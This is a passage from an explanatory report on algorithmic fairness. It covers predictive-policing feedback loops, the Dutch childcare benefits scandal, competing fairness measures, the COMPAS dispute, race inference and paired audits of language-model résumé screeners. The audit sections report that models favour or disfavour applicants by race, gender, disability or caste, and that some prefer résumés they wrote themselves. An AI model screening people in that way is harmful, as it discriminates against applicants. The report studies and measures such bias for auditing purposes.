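They also ran the model with data from Oakland, California, building on a 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac. When patrols were split between two areas, estimates of drug use implied that one should receive 56.7% of them. When the system learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it ended up sending all patrols to that area. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

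The proposed correction discards crime records from each area in proportion to how often police patrol it. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the extra patrols no longer make A appear to have more crime. In the Oakland simulations, this brought the urn model's estimates close to the true proportions. It also worked on PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, although PredPol's forecasts stayed noisy. The method assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it might fail otherwise.

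Newer evidence suggests that predictive policing is not always more biased than hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with many recent crimes. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot-spot methods in a simulation of 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, and both approaches produced feedback loops. PredPol divided patrols most evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of eight scenarios and was usually the most accurate. In some scenarios, the feedback loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol amplified bias faster and could do worse over a longer period, though on one measure a hot-spot method that used only the latest month of data drifted fastest.

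There is less evidence from the field than from simulations. A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when analysts chose the patrol areas and days when an algorithm did. As Semsar and colleagues point out, the trial did not examine where patrols become concentrated after the algorithm has been in use for a long time. The simulations are strong evidence that feedback loops can form, but the direction and size of the loops depend on the city, and a police force that replaces the software with hot-spot maps may still have the problem.

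### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to a widely used estimate. Many had to repay their benefits in full, often tens of thousands of euros. The selection of whom to check was partly automated. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the system in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), its decision to fine the finance minister.

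From 2013, the benefits office used a self-learning model with dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, to estimate the risk that an application contained an error. Each month the model scored every application, and an employee reviewed the 100 with the highest scores. From March 2016 or earlier until October 2018, one indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Dual nationals counted as Dutch if one of their nationalities was Dutch. Not being Dutch could raise an applicant's score in combination with other indicators.

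The minister said the office had added the indicator because of the results of earlier checks. Those results can be skewed by the same feedback loop as patrol data. Suppose that 5% of applications in every group contain an error, and inspectors check 1,000 foreign applicants and 200 Dutch ones. They find 50 errors among the foreign applicants and 10 among the Dutch, and an office that looks only at those totals would conclude that foreigners are the greater risk. This explanation is possible but undocumented, though the minister conceded that the indicator had no proper objective basis.

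Nationality had some relevance, because foreign applicants qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the authority objected that the office could have used a narrower indicator of whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, EU nationality with local registration, or another nationality with a valid residence permit. That would have covered eligibility without marking every foreigner as a higher risk. The authority found the office's indicator discriminatory and fined the minister €2.75 million for this and two other uses of nationality data.

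The model accounts for only part of the scandal. At 100 reviews a month, it selected roughly 3,000 applications while the nationality indicator is known to have been active, and the wrongful accusations began years before the model existed. Staff also searched by nationality themselves. In 2014, after a sign of fraud, they requested data on all 6,074 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Staff may also have used the model's scores outside the monthly reviews, and in 2022 the government promised an outside inquiry into how widely they had done so.

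A separate fraud blacklist named 270,000 people, according to the Associated Press's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The authority's chairman told DutchNews.nl (2025) that officials had treated gifts to mosques as a risk factor, as well as high healthcare bills if the person had an Eastern European-sounding surname. Deleting nationality from such a list would have left obvious substitutes for it.

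Several checks that might have exposed the problem failed. The authority advised in 2012 that the state should stop processing unnecessary data on dual nationality, but the benefits office kept such data until 2020. In July 2017 the head of the tax administration told the authority that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks, and the office did not correct this until April 2019. Courts offered little protection because judges reviewed the written grounds for a decision and did not ask how the office had chosen whom to check, according to the national human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens. The institute therefore looked for statistical patterns itself. Its inquiry, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), found that the office's methods had affected people of foreign origin considerably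 more often. This was enough to presume indirect discrimination, so the office had to prove otherwise in each complaint.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but compensation is still under way. By mid-2026 officials had completed nearly all the individual assessments and were settling claims for additional damages, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), a progress report published on 1848.nl. One foundation handling these claims was processing about 300 a month and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

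Officials also made selection errors in the compensation scheme, wrongly recognising at least 20,000 parents as victims and paying each of them €30,000 or more, according to sources of the newspaper NRC cited in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). This delayed help for people the state had actually harmed. The state's liability may still grow. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), the members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about a ruling published on 25 November 2026, in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

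### Checks an operator can run

An operator can start by trying to predict the protected attribute from the other features. This requires knowing the attribute for at least a sample of people, such as from a voluntary survey that the operator stores separately from the scoring system. The operator trains a model on part of the sample and tests it on the rest. In the district example, guessing "B" for every northerner and "A" for every southerner is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Removing one feature at a time and repeating the test shows which features contribute most, although if two features carry the same information, removing only one of them may barely change the accuracy.

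A successful prediction shows that the model could use a proxy, but not that it does or that the feature is illegitimate. The operator should next check whether the feature predicts the outcome within each group. In the example, managers in both districts hired 30% of group A and 15% of group B. District predicts hiring only when the groups are pooled, so it is only a stand-in for group membership and the operator has no reason to keep it. A feature that predicts the outcome within each group may be useful if the labels are sound.

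To compare label quality between groups, the operator can randomly sample past decisions from each group and ask experienced reviewers to judge them again without seeing names, addresses or the original result. Suppose the reviewers look at 200 rejected applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and would have interviewed 20 from A and 50 from B. The rejection label is then wrong for 10% of the sampled applicants from A and 25% of those from B, and a model trained on it will underrate B. Reviewers may share the preferences of the managers who made the original decisions, so an independent outcome such as later job performance is a useful comparison. The operator should also count the records and missing values for each group.

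Neither check can show what happened to people the system never selected. To find out, the operator has to handle a random sample of cases without regard to the score. A benefits office with capacity for 100 checks a month could spend 80 on the highest scores and 20 on applications drawn at random. Because the score played no part in choosing those 20, they give an unbiased estimate of how often each group makes errors. Dutch guidance on risk profiling recommends replacing the profile with random checks whenever an agency doubts that the profile works.

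The sample has to be large enough to measure the error rate in the smallest group that matters. Twenty random checks a month amount to 240 a year, and if 10% of applicants are foreign, only about 24 of those checks will concern them. An error rate of 20% among 24 people has a margin of roughly 16 percentage points, which is too wide to support many conclusions. Drawing 120 people from each group narrows the margin to about 7 points. To estimate the overall rate, the operator then has to weight each group by its true share of applicants.

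Random selection finds fewer errors per check than selection by score, and it puts some people through a review that their score would have spared them. An employer can limit the downside by interviewing a few low-scoring applicants rather than hiring them, though an interview reveals less than a year's work. The operator of a feed can apply random selection by showing a small share of posts regardless of their predicted engagement. Otherwise the operator learns little about how users would react to posts ranked too low to be seen.

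## Measuring differences between groups in a system's decisions

An operator who has checked the training data still has to compare the finished system's decisions across groups. Those decisions can treat groups equally on one measure and unequally on another, and people who disagree about whether a system discriminates are often using different measures.

Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 500 are qualified, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 300 are qualified. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones. It therefore selects 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people from A, and 240 qualified and 140 unqualified people from B.

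| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Complaint it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Selected ÷ everyone in the group | 500/1,000 = 50% | 380/1,000 = 38% | Too few of us get through |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Qualified people selected ÷ all qualified | 400/500 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% | The tool rejects more of our qualified people |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified | 100/500 = 20% | 140/700 = 20% | The tool makes more mistakes in the other group's favour |
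| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | Qualified people selected ÷ all selected | 400/500 = 80% | 240/380 = 63% | Being selected means less for one group |
| Calibration | Qualified people with a given score ÷ everyone with that score | Selected 80%, rejected 20% | Selected 63%, rejected 10% | The same score means different things |

Both groups have the same error rates, but applicants from B are 0.76 times as likely to be selected as applicants from A. Precision is lower for B because B has more unqualified applicants. At the same 20% error rate, 140 of them are selected, compared with 100 from A.

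The example tool has only two scores, "select" and "reject". With a finer scale, scores can be calibrated even if precision differs between groups. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that in both groups 90% of people who score 0.9 are qualified and 60% of people who score 0.6 are qualified. If everyone selected from A scores 0.9 and everyone selected from B scores 0.6, precision is 90% for A and 60% for B.

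The measures also need different data. A selection rate requires only the decisions. Precision requires knowing whether the selected people were qualified, and the two error rates require knowing this about the rejected people too. The employer could estimate it by interviewing a random 100 of the 620 people rejected from B. On average, about 10 would be qualified, which implies about 60 among all 620. Every measure except the selection rate also depends on a sound definition of "qualified". The hospital software, for example, looked fair only when checked against cost.

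Selection rates are popular because they are easy to compute, but they don't measure whether a tool picks the right people. An employer who drew lots would select both groups at about the same rate. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested accuracy and equal selection separately. They built pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications plus at least one more, and asked nine language models, now superseded, to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate, choosing the stronger candidate in about 96% of pairs, but when choosing between equally qualified candidates, it favoured some demographic groups over others. GPT-5 was slightly less accurate but chose the groups at nearly equal rates.

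### Why the measures conflict

The measures conflict because they are linked by arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, also called its base rate. In a group of N people, the tool selects p × N × TPR qualified people and (1 − p) × N × FPR unqualified ones. By the definition of precision, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those selected is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

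[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Group A's false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 20%. If the employer also wants a precision of 80% for B, while still selecting 80% of B's qualified applicants, B's false positive rate must be (0.3/0.7) × 0.25 × 0.80 = 8.6%. An unqualified applicant from A would then be more than twice as likely to be selected as one from B.

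The table compares three versions of the tool. All three treat A the same way and select 240 of B's 300 qualified applicants.

| | Group A | B, equal error rates | B, equal precision | B, equal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified people selected | 100 | 140 | 60 | 260 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 8.6% | 37% |
| Precision | 80% | 63% | 80% | 48% |

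Equalising precision lowers the selection ratio from 0.76 to 0.60, and equalising selection rates leaves B with a precision of 48%. The employer also cannot raise B's precision to 80% just by selecting more of its qualified applicants. With a false positive rate of 20%, the tool selects 140 unqualified people from B, so it would need to select 560 qualified ones, and B has only 300.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to prove that if two groups have different base rates, a tool with equal precision for both cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. (The false negative rate is the share of qualified people the tool rejects, or 1 − TPR.) The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the tool never selects an unqualified person, because precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in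 both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who score 0.7, 70% are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
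- **Balance for the negative class:** unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let x be the average score of qualified people and y that of unqualified people, the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of qualified people, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or

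(1 − p)y = p(1 − x)

For A, this means that y = 1 − x, and for B, that y = 0.43(1 − x). Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that for all three conditions to hold even approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal.

Neither result depends on how the system produces its scores, so a human decision-maker faces the same limits. The theorems rule out equality on all the measures at once, but an operator can still choose which measure to equalise and reduce the differences on the others.

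### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program sold by the company Northpointe. It scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and searched public records for new arrests within two years of being scored. Here a "positive" is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant.

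ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk and reported these results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe instead compared precision. A higher-risk score was about equally likely to be right for both groups, and the company argued that such a test could not be biased. Other researchers defended COMPAS by arguing that it was calibrated. Some critics also thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova found that large differences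 in error rates remained at the higher cut-off they preferred.

Both sides' figures were broadly right. With different base rates and similar precision, some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable, but its size was not fixed. If COMPAS had identified 72% of white reoffenders, as it did of Black reoffenders, at the same 59% precision, then by the identity the false positive rate would have been 32% for white defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants, and the false negative rates would have been equal.

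ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four research groups had independently found the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates. One of the researchers, Nathan Srebro, objected that equal precision leaves one group "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the predictions. Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that errors were equally common in both groups. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose to 69% for Black defendants, so the label no longer meant the same thing for both groups. She acknowledged that equal outcomes would require treating people differently.

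ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year file included 998 reoffenders whom ProPublica could not have followed for two years. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes precision substantially. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive rates count only people who did not reoffend and so stay the same, and the false negative rates barely change.

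Both sides also counted arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the data overstate the difference in base rates, and none of these measures can correct for that.

### The four-fifths rule and sample size

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used in enforcing US employment discrimination law, divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. In the example, the ratio is 38% divided by 50%, or 0.76, which falls below that threshold.

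The ratio ignores chance. As *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out, that makes the rule easy to use but also quick to raise an alarm in small samples. If two groups of 50 have the same true selection rate of 50%, one of them will still fall below the 0.8 line about a quarter of the time. Auditors therefore add a test of statistical significance, usually

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and s is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more counts as significant, because chance alone would produce a difference that large in either direction only about 5% of the time.

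With 1,000 people in each group, 50% against 38% gives a z of 5.4, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. With 50 in each group, the same rates give a z of 1.2, which is not significant. But the smaller sample doesn't show that the tool treats the groups equally, because it is compatible with anything from a 31-point advantage for A to a 7-point advantage for B. The difference would become significant at about 132 people per group. Very large samples can make even small differences significant, such as 50% against 49% with 20,000 per group, though few people would think that difference serious.

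Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose that operators should not act on the size of a gap alone. Their procedure also considers the probability that the gap exceeds a level that matters, how uncertain the estimate is, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. It then recommends correcting the system, collecting more data, monitoring the system, or taking no action for now. In simulations, this reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the gap alone. The simulations used assumed values for these losses, and a real operator has to set its own. With 50 applicants per group, the employer in the example should probably collect more data, and with 1,000 it should look for the cause.

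The operator also has to decide which decisions to count together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used screening games from the vendor pymetrics. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, and an earlier analysis by the vendor's own researchers had also found nothing that called for scrutiny.

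The results were different when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately. Among the 772 positions with enough data, 17.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant difference. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. After the correction, 10.6% of positions were still flagged, and these had received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The vendor aimed to remove bias from every model it built, and the games contained no names or other obvious signs of race.

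*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the choice between a ratio and a difference can change the conclusion. If a tool accepts 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is about 0.95, which looks nearly equal. But the tool rejects 5% of the first group and 10% of the second, so members of the second group are twice as likely to be rejected.

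### Intersections and hidden effects

Checking race and sex separately can miss a large gap. Suppose that A and B each contain 500 men and 500 women, and that the tool selects these shares:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Group B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by sex show no difference in selection rates, but women in racial group A and men in racial group B are only two-thirds as likely to be selected as men in A and women in B.

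New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of some hiring tools, including ratios for combinations of race and sex. Its rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that auditors do this because they consider such groups too small for meaningful statistics, which can exclude the people most exposed to bias. Sample size is a real concern, since 2% of 1,000 applicants is only 20 people, but the operator can combine several months of data or publish the count with its uncertainty instead of dropping the group.

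Equal outcomes can also hide effects that cancel each other out. In 6 of their 120 tests of résumé screeners, Yu and colleagues found that gender or race directly pushed scores one way while its effects through qualifications, names and home states pushed them the other way, leaving almost no overall gap. In another 6 tests, the only significant effect came through education and experience, which an employer might be able to justify. Comparing groups cannot separate these causes, but paired tests, which change only a signal of group membership, can detect some of the direct effects.

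### When nobody recorded the group

Operators often do not know which group each person belongs to. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Asking people directly is usually best, but those who answer may differ from those who don't.

American auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

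P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(k | s) × P(g | k)]

where the sum runs over every group k. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a neighbourhood contains 3 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%.

An auditor can use these probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to one group. The person above would count as 0.67 of an applicant in the selection rate for Black applicants and 0.33 of an applicant in the rate for white applicants. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system of this kind.

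The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and address are unrelated. *STRATA* (2025) cites research showing that BISG often misclassifies minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white, and that such errors biased measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%. Gaps in the census add to these errors. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

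Even random errors in assigning people to groups can hide a gap. Suppose the employer in the example wrongly assigns 15% of each group to the other. A's measured selection rate falls from 50% to 48.2%, and B's rises from 38% to 39.8%. The ratio rises to 0.83, so a tool that failed the four-fifths rule now passes it. Errors that depend on wealth can instead exaggerate a gap. If successful members of a minority are counted as white, the minority will look less successful than it really is.

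*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) found that BISG generally makes disparities look smaller. Its correction, BIRDiE, reduced the error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration among North Carolina voters. BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. That is plausible for party registration but doubtful for a résumé screener that reads surnames, because the name itself may affect the screener's decisions.

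Outside the United States, operators may lack the tables of names by race that BISG needs. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces them with lists of names typical of each group. In tests that included American voter files and religious sects in Lebanon, it was about as accurate as BISG and gave nearly identical estimates of group disparities. Operators using any of these methods should first test it on people whose group is known, and report how many people's groups were inferred or unknown.

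### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure should start from who suffers when the system is wrong. A hiring screener can reject qualified applicants, so employers should compare true positive rates first. Courts and benefits offices should compare false positive rates, because a false positive can keep a defendant who would not have reoffended in jail or put an honest parent under investigation. If a judge or doctor will read the score and make the decision, calibration matters most, because otherwise they would have to interpret the same score differently for each group.

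Selection rates deserve more weight when the operator has reason to distrust the record of who is qualified. If B's base rate of 30% comes from managers who underrated B's applicants, a tool with equal error rates would reproduce their judgment. But if the 30% is accurate and the requirements are necessary for the job, requiring equal selection rates means selecting more unqualified people from B or rejecting more qualified people from A.

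Experts and the public may prefer different measures of fairness. *I think this is fair* (2025) describes a study in which stakeholders assessed the fairness of an AI system for credit decisions. They most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. They chose equal true positive rates 20 times. AI experts appear to use counterfactual fairness less often, and they often apply one measure to every characteristic, which only six participants did. An operator who consults the people affected may therefore need to report more than one measure, although consultation cannot remove the conflicts between measures.

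The operator should choose the main measure, and the smallest gap that would require action, before seeing any results. Otherwise it can search for a measure on which the system looks fair. New York's law makes a similar search possible, because it does not say which data an audit must use or how recent they must be. The operator can also use the chosen gap to work out how much data the audit needs. To distinguish a true positive rate of 80% from one of 70%, the employer needs about 145 qualified people in each group. In group B, where 30% are qualified, it would have to assess about 480 applicants, including those the tool rejected.

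## Testing a language model that screens people

An employer that screens applicants with a language model can test it for discrimination before anyone applies, by having it score invented résumés that differ only in a name or another signal of group membership. Economists first used this method, called a paired test, on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan reported in 2004 that fictitious résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than the same résumés with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

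### How a paired test works

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real American job postings, they created four pairs of applicants, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one was given a name from a list of distinctively Black names and the other a name from a list of distinctively White names.

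The researchers used the same prompt throughout, instructing the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They had it assess each applicant separately, with one posting at a time. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, to zero.

The analysis uses only the pairs that disagree. If both applicants receive a "yes" or both receive a "no", the pair adds nothing to the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-coded applicant succeeds, and c the number in which only the Black-coded applicant does. If names make no systematic difference, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even:

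χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so the statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. An even split would have put 698 pairs on each side, and chance would seldom move either count by more than about 37. The size of the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names.

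McNemar's test treats every pair as independent, but four pairs that share a job posting are not. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings, and their main conclusions stayed the same.

### A gap that changed direction

The table gives the results for seven of the 14 models. "None" means that the gap was not statistically significant.

| Model and release date | Share of "yes" | Only White-coded name succeeds | Only Black-coded name succeeds | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
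|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for White | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | None | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black | 1.85 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black | 0.84 for women |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | None | 0.68 for women |
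| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | None | None |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for Black | 0.67 for women |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-coded names. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black-coded names. Two more did so by about 0.4 points, but those results are no longer significant after correcting for the 14 models tested. The other four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues also tested 13 of the models for gender, with 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten models favoured women and two showed no gap.

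A model with no average gap may still give different answers to matched applicants. GPT-oss-120b did so in 2,803 pairs (11.7%), twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. These disagreements favoured each race almost equally often, but many individual applicants would have had a different result under another name. Some of these reversals may be noise, because a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*). Submitting each file twice under the same name would show how often that happens.

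Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models from copying old hiring patterns to favouring minority names, and then towards neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and doing so would require comparing the same model before and after post-training. The evidence for a reversal between generations also depends on a single model from 2023. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the set, still had one of the largest gaps.

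The set-up was also simpler than most real screening. The jobs were all entry-level, and the researchers gave the model the employer, title, location and date of each posting but no list of requirements. They switched off models' reasoning before answering where they could. A yes-or-no answer also hides any preference too small to change the decision.

### Audits that point in other directions

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They placed 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field and asked the models for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. They planned 36 comparisons between White-coded names and another group's names, and none was significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black-coded and White-coded names was 0.2 points, with a margin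 of error that included zero. This is consistent with name effects having shrunk, although an average over five models can hide a gap in one of them.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found much larger gaps in older models, up to 12 points. These always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. When Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified people, the models showed a similar tendency and selected White men least often.

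Researchers test race and gender most, and the results for other characteristics do not follow the same pattern. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, compared applicants with the same qualifications, race and gender. Models consistently favoured applicants who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. An employer that collects disability status for its diversity statistics therefore has a strong reason to keep that answer out of the model's input. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes disability bias in hiring systems as underexamined.

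*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested for caste bias by comparing surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other Indian surnames. Across four models, it found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting, but some individual pairs of applicants received very different scores. GPT-OSS-120B gave two applicants called Pooja 85 each for the same résumé. After the researchers removed two qualifications from it, the one with the Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname scored 55 and the other 78. In other pairs, the applicant with the Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname scored higher. Earlier research on caste is also mixed. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another, on interview transcripts, found no significant effect.

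Evidence on age is thin. Yashwant and colleagues, who work mainly at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, included age and disability among the signals they added to invented résumés. They used software that ranks applicants by how similar their résumés are to a job description. For every signal, changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within the study's tolerances. Two measures of ranking quality raised borderline warnings, but one of these was for the neutral résumés and so cannot be a sign of bias. The example covered only 100 base applicants and five jobs.

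Audits that signal race through names may also miss how a model reacts to dialect. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge this limit in their own work and cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models responded more favourably to an explicit demographic label than to indirect signals of the same demographic. An applicant's cover letter or recorded interview could contain such indirect signals even if the employer hides the name.

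Models can also favour a style of writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models favoured résumés they had written over equivalent ones written by humans, even after the researchers controlled for quality, and that the bias was stronger in larger models. This gives an advantage to applicants who happen to use the same model as the employer. It is not discrimination on a protected attribute, but it could disadvantage a group that uses such tools less.

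### How the design of a test changes its result

Audits disagree partly because they use different prompts. Karvonen and Marks began with a simple prompt that included an instruction not to discriminate, and the gaps were small. When they added a real company's name and location and a description of its culture, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. With the description of Meta, three leading commercial models of the time developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

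Rewording the prompt seems to matter less. Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect from two paraphrases of their instructions, and Castleman and colleagues got similar results from three versions of theirs. An employer should therefore worry more about leaving parts of the real prompt out of the test than about matching its exact wording.

The order of candidates can create a false gap between groups. Suppose a model picks the first résumé 60% of the time, regardless of the name on it. If the tester always puts the White-coded name first, White-coded applicants will win 60% of the comparisons, and the result will look like racial bias. Running each pair in both orders removes this error. Testers cannot assume that a model favors the first candidate. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for the first candidate, but all four models in Roy and colleagues' study picked the stronger résumé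 more often when it came second. When the stronger résumé came first, two of the four picked it less than half the time.

Results can depend even more on whether the model may declare a tie. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 620 résumés with different signs of ethnic background. When the models had to choose between an Anglo résumé and one from another group, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap vanished. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 an artefact because the forced answers depended heavily on the résumé's position and how complete it looked. That is a good reason not to read the ratio as evidence of prejudice. But an employer with one interview to offer also has to force a choice, and if its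 software does so in the same way, the disparity will affect real applicants, so the test should allow ties only if the working system does.

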